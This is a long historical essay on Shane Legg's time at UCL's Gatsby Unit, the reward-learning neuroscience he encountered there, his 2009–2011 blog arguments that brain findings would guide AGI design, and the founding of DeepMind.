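# Shane Legg at the Gatsby Unit and the idea that brain science would guide the way to AGI

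## Legg's postdoc and the brain science he met there

Shane Legg is a machine learning researcher from New Zealand who co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people typically can. Around the time of the founding, Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. On his blog, Vetta, he argued that findings about the brain, especially about how it learns from reward, would narrow the search for a workable AGI design. Some of the most important of those findings came from people at the Unit.

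Legg came to neuroscience late, after training in mathematics and then writing software. He wrote it mostly for American AI companies, according to his biography in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), the notice for a seminar he gave in Oxford. A 2023 TIME profile attributes his return to university to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which led him to estimate a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal agents. He finished it in 2008 with a thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, which won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He then did a postdoc in finance at the University of Lugano before joining the Gatsby Unit.

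Legg was at the Unit by 2009 and still there on 10 March 2010, the date of the Oxford seminar. The seminar notice also mentions a Swiss National Science Foundation research grant he received after his doctorate, but not whether it paid for the finance post, the London one or both. It is less clear what he worked on. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of December 2009, he wrote that he had been exposed to far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and in the comments he named Peter Dayan as his current supervisor. He mentioned a talk to the Unit about the singularity (the idea that technological progress will accelerate uncontrollably once machines are smarter than people) and a survey paper for AGI designers that he might write with Gatsby neuroscientists but had no time for. He described no experiment or model of his own. On this evidence, Legg mainly read neuroscience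 research and had unusually good access to the people doing it.

University College London opened the Unit in 1998 with money from David Sainsbury's charitable foundation. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* lists five faculty members, about ten postdocs and about fifteen research students, who study perception and action in brains and machines, with an emphasis on learning. Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* describes its strengths as theoretical neuroscience and statistical machine learning, so someone with Legg's background was less out of place there than the word "neuroscience" suggests. Dayan, whom David Sainsbury lists as the Unit's director, had spent much of his career working where the two subjects overlap.

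### What AIXI left open

Legg's doctoral work had given him a precise account of what an ideal agent would do but very little on how to build one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes this ideal agent, AIXI, as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Because it does not know what kind of world it is in, it starts with every computer program that could be producing what it sees and rules out those whose output contradicts the history so far. It weights the remaining programs by length, halving a program's weight for each extra bit, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over all the steps left.

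No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter regards AIXI as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm because it is only "limit-computable". This means a machine could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived a measure of intelligence from the same mathematics. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more, and AIXI scores highest by construction. But an agent with almost any internal machinery could score highly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later pointed out that an agent could do well by memorising AIXI's first k actions,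 if k is large enough, because the measure discounts later rewards. They also showed that AIXI's highest score depends on the test and the agent sharing a reference computer, which determines which programs count as short.

Computable approximations of AIXI did exist. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) mentions one that uses Monte Carlo methods, sampling possible futures at random instead of going through them all. But most of the engineering problem is deciding what to approximate and how, and the definition of AIXI doesn't help with that. Legg thought the brain was worth studying because it is a general learner that runs on finite hardware.

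### Learning from reward, one prediction at a time

AIXI and the brain research at the Gatsby Unit both involve reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The term's meaning varies a little between fields. Collins and Cockburn explain that computer scientists use it for a class of problems and algorithms. Behavioural scientists use it for learning in which a valued outcome strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Neuroscientists mostly use it for changes in the brain's wiring that depend on dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to signal to others.

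Reinforcement learning is hard mainly because rewards often come late. A rat in a maze may turn left now and find food a minute later, and it needs some way to credit the turn for the food. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, handles this by using each prediction of reward to correct the one made a moment before.

Write V(s) for the total future reward that the learner expects from situation s, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the predictions are right, the value of a situation equals, on average, the reward that comes on leaving it plus the discounted value of the next situation. Any mismatch is the temporal difference error:

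δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ is the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it got on the way. The learner adjusts its old prediction by a fraction α of the error δ, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the trial, because δ is available one step later.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it. Set γ = 1 (no discounting) and α = 0.5, and hold the value of the wait before the light at 0, since the animal can't predict when the light will come.

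On trial 1 the light has a value of 0, so its onset produces no error. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On trial 2 the light moves the animal from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.5, which produces an error of 0.5 before the juice arrives. The animal already expects half of the juice's value, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On trial 3 the light is worth 0.75, so the error is 0.75 at the light and 0.25 at the juice.

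| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, the error at the light rises towards 1 and the error at the juice falls towards 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice on trial 4, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

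### The dopamine recordings

Dopamine neurons in the monkey brain behave much like the numbers in that table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys with temporal difference theory. These neurons are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send fibres to areas involved in motivation and choice, including the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain.

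In one task, an untrained monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired their burst after the light instead of after the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate at the time the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and no outside event marked the moment. Each response occurred in between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons.

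That dip is the most telling part of the result, because a neuron that simply responded to pleasant things would not go quiet at a particular moment when nothing was happening. Hollerman and Schultz (1998) also found that, while the monkey was still learning, the response to juice shrank as the juice became more predictable, much as the error at the juice gradually shrinks in the example.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had already worked out a theory of these responses, and the 1997 paper simulated it for a light that came on 20 time steps before a reward. To connect the two, the model represents the light as a series of internal signals, one for each time step since it came on, each with its own adjustable weight. The simulated error matched the neurons' activity over the course of learning. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track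 of a stimulus over such an interval, so this part of the model was a convenient assumption.

The match is a little less surprising than it looks, because Sutton and Barto's algorithm originally drew on data about how animals learn predictions. One such finding is "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light predicts food, and then gets the same food after the light and a sound together, learns nothing about the sound, as if it learned only from surprises. An algorithm based partly on such findings was always likely to describe animal behaviour. But it was not based on recordings of midbrain neurons, so a designer of learning machines can treat its agreement with their firing as real evidence.

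A plain reward prediction error doesn't explain why the neurons also fired at new stimuli that made the monkeys turn and look, at least for the first few presentations. The recordings also showed only correlation, though other work pointed the same way. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs are slower to learn to press a bar for food, and rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with these neurons, often in preference to eating. By 2009 the idea had also passed stricter tests. Niv (2009), in *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for machine learning researchers, presented dopamine as the field's "success story" and cited a 2005 study in which Bayer and Glimcher compared measured firing rates with the errors the model predicted.

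### Which algorithm?

An animal needs more than a prediction error to choose what to do, and machine learning offered three standard methods for using the error to learn which actions to choose. In an actor-critic scheme, a "critic" learns the values of situations and a separate "actor" learns which action to prefer in each, with the same error training both. Q-learning and Sarsa have no separate actor and instead store a value for every action in every situation. To update that value, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next.

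The evidence for an actor-critic came largely from brain scans. In a 2004 experiment by O'Doherty and colleagues that Niv described, some people chose between stimuli that led to reward at different rates, while others only indicated which side a computer had picked. Activity in the lower (ventral) striatum followed the prediction error in both groups. Activity in the upper (dorsal) striatum followed it only in people who were choosing, as would be expected if the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal. Niv called the evidence "not at all conclusive". Scanners of the time measured blood oxygen over five to ten seconds in blocks about three millimetres across, while dopamine bursts last a fraction of a second.

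Sarsa and Q-learning differ in what they predict about an animal's dopamine burst when it has seen its options but not yet moved. Under Sarsa, the burst should depend on the option the animal is about to take, while under Q-learning it should depend on the better option, whichever the animal takes. Morris and colleagues found the Sarsa pattern in recordings from monkeys, and Roesch and colleagues found the Q-learning pattern in rats. But the studies also differed in midbrain region, amount of training and task. "The jury is still out," Niv told the machine learning audience, and asked for more recordings in tasks designed to separate the two. In his post of December 2009, Legg still treated the same three candidates as possible.

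### Two controllers

Actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa are all model-free, which means they choose actions using stored values learned from past reward. A stored value changes only with new experience, even when the animal already has information showing that the value is wrong. Experiments showed that animals sometimes have this weakness.

The test is reward devaluation. An experimenter trains hungry rats to press a lever that drops a food pellet into a tray, and then to go to the tray and eat. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable to the rats, either by letting them eat until they are full or by pairing the pellets with illness. Then the rats get the lever back, but no pellets come, so they cannot learn anything new about the consequences of pressing. A rat that now presses less must be using what it knows about the outcome. One that keeps pressing for food it does not want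 is acting from habit, rather like the person in Drummond and Niv (2020) who turns towards an old address.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, who all had posts at the Gatsby Unit at the time, set out the pattern of results in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005).

- After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food. After extensive training on one lever with one food, they go on pressing.
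- Rats that have learned two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.
- Going to the tray, the last action before the food, also seems to stay sensitive when lever pressing has turned into a habit.
- Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learn the task fairly normally but do not form the habit, however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex does the reverse, and such rats behave habitually after only moderate training.

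The lesion results are hard to explain with a single system. Each kind of damage removes one style of behaviour but leaves the animal able to work the lever in the other.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the habit system is a model-free learner of the temporal difference kind, and that the prefrontal system is model-based. A model-based system works out the consequences of actions by using an internal model of the world to search forward through a tree of possibilities. In an example from Niv's tutorial, going left leads to a place with rewards of 4 and 0 on offer, and going right leads to a place with 1 and 2. After enough experience, a model-free learner has stored "left = 4, right = 2". A model-based learner gets the same two numbers by looking ahead. If the animal then falls ill after eating the food worth 4, that food becomes worth nothing. The model-based learner looks ahead again,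 finds 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and switches to going right. The model-free learner still favours left, because it needs new trips there to lower the stored value.

If both systems are running they will disagree, so the theory needs a rule for choosing between them. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain estimates how uncertain each system's prediction is and acts on the less uncertain one. The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. A model-free learner uses experience inefficiently, because information about a reward travels back only one step at a time. A model-based learner learns more from each trial, but long searches are error-prone and need shortcuts, and the theory adds a little noise for each step of looking ahead. It also assumes that the world may change at any time, so old experience becomes less and less relevant and neither system's uncertainty falls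 to zero.

With those assumptions, simulations reproduced the rats' behaviour. Both systems began equally uncertain, but the model-based one was less uncertain early on because a single rewarded trial updated all its values at once. With long training, the model-free system took control of the lever press, because the model-based system needed an extra step of noisy search to evaluate it. Going to the tray was one step nearer the food and stayed under model-based control. With two actions and two foods, the animal had less experience of each. This hurt the model-free system more, because it used experience less efficiently, so the model-based system kept control.

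This elegant account explains why a brain would keep both methods, since each is more accurate in some circumstances, but some parts of it are better supported than others. Daw and colleagues wanted a common explanation for a pattern of results and did not try to fit exact response rates. They conceded that the evidence on going to the tray was less persuasive than the rest (in the experiment they used, the effect was significant only after pooling several groups of rats). In a longer chapter, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (2005), they called the evidence placing model-based control in the prefrontal cortex "rather more flimsy" than the evidence tying habits to the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. None of the rat experiments measured uncertainty in the brain, so the choice rule is inferred from which system wins. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues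 have since argued that the pairing of habits with model-free learning needs revision. The evidence that animals both store values and look ahead is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this account of how they switch between the two.

Someone looking for a design to copy faced a larger gap than any of these. According to Niv's tutorial, neuroscientists knew a great deal about anatomy and quite a bit about single neurons, but they were in general still "in the dark" about networks of neurons, and the link between the rules by which connections change and what the brain computes was essentially unknown. The reward theories assumed that something else in the brain had already turned sights and sounds into a tidy set of situations for the learner to value. In 2009, how the brain does that was mostly a question about the cortex, its folded outer layer, and the dopamine work didn't answer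 it.

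## What Legg argued on his blog and in talks, 2009 to 2011

Legg knew about that gap and built his argument around it. He made the argument most fully in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of predictions, and in his replies to readers' comments on it. He thought computers would soon be fast enough for AGI but researchers lacked the right algorithms. He thought they could learn where to look for some of these by studying the brain, and he expected the rest to come from machine learning.

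### Computing power and algorithms

The post starts with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years. Legg extended the trend to about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and expected 10^20 before 2030, which he called "just plain nuts". Desktop machines were following a similar trend. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13 operations a second on one standard kind of calculation. He had also read a paper in which weaker cards trained large deep belief networks (many-layered neural networks that learn to model their data one layer at a time) about 100 times faster than ordinary processors did.

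Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to decide whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

One reader doubted that hardware was heading in the right direction, since the brain runs on only about 30 watts. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. By that rule, a chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, does ten times the work for the same energy, provided the problem can be split into enough small parts. Neurons fire only hundreds of times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second. Legg saw graphics cards as a step towards the brain's approach, though still many orders of magnitude away from it.

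Other people in the same circles also put algorithms first. In *AI*, a series of blog posts about the field's prospects, David Wood (2010) repeated a calculation by Geordie Rose of the quantum computing company D-Wave. A 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 algorithm would take ten years to factor a 75-digit number, while a 1977 Apple II running a 2007 algorithm would take three years. Factoring is a precisely defined problem, so it is easy to tell when a new method is better. AGI had no comparable measure of progress, and Wood complained that he could find no roadmap of the remaining software steps. Legg's post offered something like the start of a roadmap, because it separated the parts of the brain that he thought people understood from the part they didn't.

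### Reward learning and the cortex

Legg said neuroscience was finding "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" in the brain. In his account, perception and action are organised in layers that cover increasingly long stretches of time, a separate motor system handles precise timing, and a reinforcement learning system sits underneath. He described this last system as essentially temporal difference learning with many additions. It gives internal rewards for informative cues, tracks uncertainty and changes in the environment, monitors context, and has both model-based and model-free modes. To him, it even seemed to reward the development of concepts.

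Legg didn't cite evidence for the items on this list. When a reader asked what to read, he recommended Dayan's papers on dopamine, Sutton and Barto's textbook, Joaquín Fuster's book *Cortex and Mind* and work by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on deep belief networks. He added that the relevant findings were "scattered all over the place", often in parts of papers or single sections of books. The dopamine results were fairly solid evidence, but readers of the blog had to trust Legg on several of the other features.

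Legg was very optimistic about reward learning. He had asked leading experts whether they would understand how it works in the human brain within ten years, and they said yes, adding that they already had a pretty good idea.

He was much gloomier about the cortex. He found it hard to tell how much real progress anyone was making. Much more detailed wiring diagrams were coming, but he didn't think wiring alone would explain much. Watching the cortex at work would be more useful, but the tools for that were limited. Even with better tools, turning the observations into a useful theory would be a major challenge. So he suspected that for the next five years, and probably longer, neuroscientists who studied the cortex would not be "of much use to AGI efforts".

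His guess was that machine learning would fill the hole within ten years. He named four lines of work:

- deep belief networks
- temporal graphical models, which represent how hidden causes change over time
- liquid computation, which sends a signal through a fixed tangle of connections and trains only the final readout
- slow feature analysis, which looks for the things in a stream of data that change slowly, as objects do compared with the pixels that depict them

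He expected these or similar methods to produce a layered model that could predict how its input would unfold and was good enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". He planned to spend most of 2010 looking into this.

Legg's proposal was therefore a hybrid from the start. It took the reward system and the overall layout from neuroscience, and the substitute for cortex from machine learning. He also did not expect anyone to reach AGI by copying a brain in detail. In the comments on *The Teenies* (2010), his post of predictions for the new decade, he estimated that hardware would be able to simulate a system of the brain's size in 15 to 25 years. But he thought scanning would lag behind, because a wiring diagram leaves out basic facts such as the strength of each connection.

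This makes the claim that brain science would guide the way to AGI narrower than it sounds. The cortex does much of the work of perception, planning and language, which is most of what people mean by general intelligence. Legg was leaving the cortex to engineers who, by his account, would get little help from neuroscientists for years.

### The hints argument

Legg explained most explicitly why neuroscience mattered in a reply to a sceptical reader, who had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI except one new idea from research on the hippocampus. Legg answered that many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. But the brain does it, and uses temporal difference learning in particular, which he called "a good hint" that it could be an important part of a working design. He also counted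 as hints the brain's switching between model-based and model-free learning, which he had blogged about a few months earlier, and its internal rewards for informative cues. As such hints pile up, he wrote, "the space in which a working design is known to exist contracts exponentially".

If the hints are independent and each rules out half of the remaining designs, a fraction (1/2)^k of the designs remains after k hints. Ten hints would leave 1/1,024 of them.

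Legg's examples aren't independent, though. Temporal difference learning is a kind of reinforcement learning, so the hint about reinforcement learning adds nothing for someone who already has the hint about temporal difference learning. Partial overlap also greatly weakens the hints' combined effect. If the first hint halves the space and each of the next nine removes only a tenth of what is left, the ten together leave 0.5 × 0.9^9, or about 19% of it.

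A thousandth of the space may also be far too much to search. If a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 possible designs. Ten perfect hints would settle ten of those choices and leave 2^90 designs, more than 10^27.

The bigger worry is that some features of the brain may be accidents of biology. Suppose there are 10,240,000 candidate designs, of which 1,024, or one in 10,000, would work. Ten independent hints, each a feature of the brain, cut the candidates to 10,000. If every working design needs all ten features, all 1,024 remain, and roughly one candidate in ten works. If the features have no bearing on whether a design works, the hints rule out good designs at the same rate as bad ones, leaving about one working design among the 10,000. A designer who tries candidates at random then has the same odds as before.

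Legg worded his claim carefully enough that this does not refute it. The brain works, so narrowing the space of designs to those with the brain's features always leaves at least one working design. But a working example shows only that a design is possible. Some of the discarded designs may also work, and may be much easier to build. Wood quoted an analogy from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who pointed out that birds are immensely complex and that working aeroplanes need far fewer moving parts. Aeroplanes have wings but don't flap them, and nobody could have worked out which of these features to copy just from knowing that birds fly.

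Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog reply to Legg's post, raised the same difficulty about the brain by asking which aspects of cortical function matter for AGI and which don't. Al Fin also asked about the centres below the cortex, the hormone system, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the blood vessels. Legg's argument offers no general way to answer these questions. Al Fin's other objection, that the cortex is "not algorithmic" and that computer scientists are bound to misread it, is weaker, because Al Fin gave no argument for it and the dopamine recordings are at least one case where an algorithm predicted what neurons would do.

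The best defence of the hints is that many of them matched methods AI researchers already used. Legg said that the brain's reward system had the features one might expect in a sophisticated reinforcement learner. A method that both evolution and engineers arrive at is less likely to be a quirk of biology, although the engineers weren't working entirely independently, since Sutton and Barto had borrowed from animal research. But finding a familiar method in the brain doesn't narrow the search much for people who already use it. It can settle whether reinforcement learning belongs in an AGI at all, and Legg used it for that. Brain research had not yet settled the choice designers faced between actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa, though Legg expected that picture to "clear up in the next year or so".

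He made a milder claim to an academic audience. In the abstract for his March 2010 seminar at the Oxford Martin School, he described the brain as still full of mysteries and promised only "useful design insights" for AGI from the fragments of knowledge that were emerging. This claim doesn't depend on any exponential contraction, and the evidence of the time supports it much better.

### Objections and replies

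Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?* reprinted the December post's passage on the brain, called Legg one of the leading AGI researchers, and generally agreed with his analysis and predictions. People who disagreed with the post wrote more interesting responses.

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the future of AI, thought Legg was overconfident in giving a 90% chance that human-level AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Shulman doubted that most people of similar ability and knowledge would give such a narrow range, and said Legg needed a good explanation of why their conclusions differed from his.

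Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that there was quite likely a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three subjects. This was a large concession, because people who study all three are likely to find early AGI plausible already, which makes their agreement weak evidence about the date. Shulman's question about everyone else remained unanswered.

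Shulman then mentioned Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience well and disagreed very strongly with the estimates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. But Legg recalled that Tenenbaum approached the problem through cognitive science, which studies the mind through behaviour and models of thinking, and he didn't expect that field to help much with AGI. Asked whether he had seen much of it, Legg said he hadn't. People had once sent him some papers to change his mind, but he found the work "shaky and speculative", almost like philosophy. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

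This is the weakest of his replies. He dismissed a field on a small sample, and his own favourite hints owed a good deal to a closely related field. Psychologists had found blocking and reward devaluation by watching what animals did, long before anyone could match an algorithm to neurons. Legg also thought the main obstacle with the cortex would be coming up with a useful conceptual understanding of it, and it isn't obvious why the study of thinking couldn't help with that.

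Legg also made his case in person, at a London meetup of readers of the forum LessWrong. One listener got the impression that reverse engineering a mind was turning out easier than expected. By this listener's account, nobody needed to work at the level of single neurons, because the functional units were groups of neurons that ran algorithms familiar from conventional AI. This summary is more confident than anything Legg wrote about the cortex. Another person, who had discussed the details with Legg, said he had left significant objections unanswered, particularly about why AI inspired by neuroscience should arrive so soon, but did not spell them out. Another suggestion in the thread was to count the researchers working on how neural connections change over the long term, on the suspicion that they were far outnumbered by those studying moment-to-moment function. This was a fair test, since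 an AGI designer would want to know how the brain learns as well as how it behaves once it has learned.

### The Halloween talk

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a two-hour talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. Wood (2009) published Legg's own outline of the talk beforehand in *Machine super intelligence*. Most of the outline covers the definition of intelligence, AIXI and a computable approximation called MC-AIXI. The brain comes up only in one question near the end, about whether we can learn "anything useful for building an AI" from it. At this point neuroscience supplemented Legg's older theoretical work.

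Legg could point to MC-AIXI as a concrete example. It could learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes in which it saw only its immediate surroundings, and a simple version of Pac-Man, without anyone programming in good strategy for each game. Work on draughts was in progress, and chess was next.

Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of the 43 slides, which gave the post its name. The slide made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

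- Desktop computers that run at a petaflop (10^15 operations a second) would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms of the deep belief network kind.
- People would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

For the last of these, Legg pointed to genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the reward system on and off to learn what each part did. He also cited the researchers' optimism, which he repeated in the December post.

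Wood's summary is a little confused technically. He puts restricted Boltzmann machines under brain reward learning, but they are the simple two-layer networks that researchers stacked to make deep belief networks. Still, the assumptions match the December post well. In both, machine learning stands in for the cortex and neuroscience explains reward.

From these assumptions Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs. Some would get promising results and then gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be about a thousand times faster than the desktops they had been using. An almost human-level algorithm might suddenly become much more capable, with unpredictable consequences. He expected that by then there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no worked-out way to make sure a very intelligent machine was safe for people.

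Legg therefore saw progress in neuroscience as a risk as well as good news. The better the hints were, the sooner someone might build a brain-like AGI, and he saw no sign that safety theory would keep up. His remark that he hoped Tenenbaum was right fits with this. Wood considered two responses. One was to shift effort from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because research goes on independently in so many countries. The other was to find reasons to believe AGI would take longer, and he called relying on that "reckless".

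One of Wood's readers suggested that people could probably make AI friendly only after they understood AGI, which might be too late. Legg took a similar position in a 2011 interview, calling the problem "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because it is hard to make something safe before knowing what it is or how it will work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but that abstract analysis would stay very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. If that is right, learning how the brain works could help with safety as well as bring the danger closer.

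### Predictions for the 2010s

In *The Teenies*, from January 2010, Legg turned some of this into predictions he could check in 2020. He expected significant progress in understanding the brain, with a rough sketch of how the whole brain works and a good grasp of some of its processes, but he thought cortical function would probably still be poorly understood.

Legg predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, especially from 2015, and that they would become more mainstream and better funded. He attributed this to faster computers, better machine learning and a better understanding of the brain's architecture. He expected some of the groups to build small AGIs that learned to do interesting things but were "nowhere near human level intelligence". He also expected worry about the dangers of AI to become less fringe, but not mainstream. He told a reader that most of the new groups would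 probably try approaches he didn't think would work, and that he cared more about whether he and a few colleagues could find their own funding.

Legg predicted that nothing would be near human level by 2020, though his most likely date for human-level AGI was 2025. The Halloween scenario may explain how he could hold both views, because in it the final stage goes quickly once a promising algorithm moves to a much bigger machine. He did not set out that reasoning in *The Teenies*.

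A year of reading neuroscience changed Legg's account of how AGI would come about, but it didn't change his predicted date. In December 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, which was later because he put a fair amount of probability on the 2030s. He also said that he had been predicting 2025 for the past ten years, and he later dated the prediction to 1999, before he started his doctorate.

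He kept the same mode and mean for his prediction at the end of 2010 and 2011. In interview answers in 2011, he gave a late arrival more probability, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Two years earlier, his 90% range had ended in 2036.

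## What DeepMind's founding and early research show

While publishing these forecasts, Legg was also looking for money to build AGI. His August 2009 blog post *Funding safe AGI* criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worried about dangerous AI. He understood its position to be that only one centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. Legg thought that betting on a single, tightly constrained project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed a parent organisation, rather like a venture capital firm for AGI, that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. It would develop general safety ideas in the background until one team made serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

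This argument doesn't rely on brain science. An organisation that backs several teams doesn't need to know in advance which design will work, whereas the hints argument he made that December was about knowing this.

In January 2010, Legg wrote in a comment under *The Teenies* that he and a few colleagues were "poking around looking at options" for funding, and that venture capitalists didn't seem like the right first source for such a project. He didn't name the colleagues or the project, but the timing suggests that it was the company that became DeepMind.

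### The founders and the first money

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at UCL, according to TIME's 2023 interview with Legg. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience, and by August 2010 he was a research fellow at the Gatsby Unit. In a later interview, he recalled that Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was an activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis.

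Hal Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* dates the company's official founding to 15 November 2010. Its name had already appeared in public that August, on a slide at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected AI to transform the world. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly so he could meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event.

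Hassabis may have reached Thiel through Legg. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes Legg as Hassabis's link to the people around the Summit. According to the post, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg clearly was part of it, since he had been speaking to such audiences for years.

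All of this rests on people's memories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on talks with rivals, mentors and business partners. Hodson's sources were mostly anonymous, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed by him. The two accounts of the Summit are compatible, but one emphasises Hassabis's persistence and the other Legg's connections.

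DeepMind raised about £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Legg's remark about venture capital held up fairly well, since Thiel was a professional investor who already believed in AGI, and the more conventional British firms were harder to persuade. Hassabis told them that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he recalled in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced. Hodson also mentions a more ordinary business model, in which the company would design games to pay for its research.

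### Whose thesis was it?

The best evidence on who brought to DeepMind the idea of using the brain as a guide to AGI comes from the weeks before the company was founded. In the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published two days before his Summit talk, Hassabis said he had started his doctorate because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. He began it in 2005, when Legg was still in Switzerland working on ideal agents, so Hassabis did not get the idea from Legg's blog.

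The Summit programme also supports this. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI" and Legg's as "Universal measures of intelligence". So Hassabis spoke about the brain, while Legg spoke about his older theoretical work.

By Hodson's account, Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two routes to AGI and that both were wrong. The first was to write down all the rules of thought by hand, which he believed could never capture anything as subtle as the mind. The second was to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel functions by watching a computer's transistors. He wanted to work at a level in between and copy the brain's general methods of processing information. For example, he said the brain replays experiences during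 sleep to draw general principles from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did the same.

In the interview he added that a machine might have to carry out these methods quite differently from a brain, because silicon has different constraints. He thought copying the brain's wiring would take at least 50 years to produce an AGI.

Legg would have agreed with most of this, but he and Hassabis differed, at least in emphasis, on where neuroscience would help. For Hassabis, the main unsolved problem was how a mind gets from perceptions to concepts, such as what a city is. He said that machine learning had no good algorithms for this, and that he and his colleagues at UCL were studying it with methods ranging from brain scans to recordings of single cells and planned to build what they found into an AGI. The cortex does much of the work of forming concepts, and Legg expected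 machine learning to replace the cortex with little help from neuroscientists.

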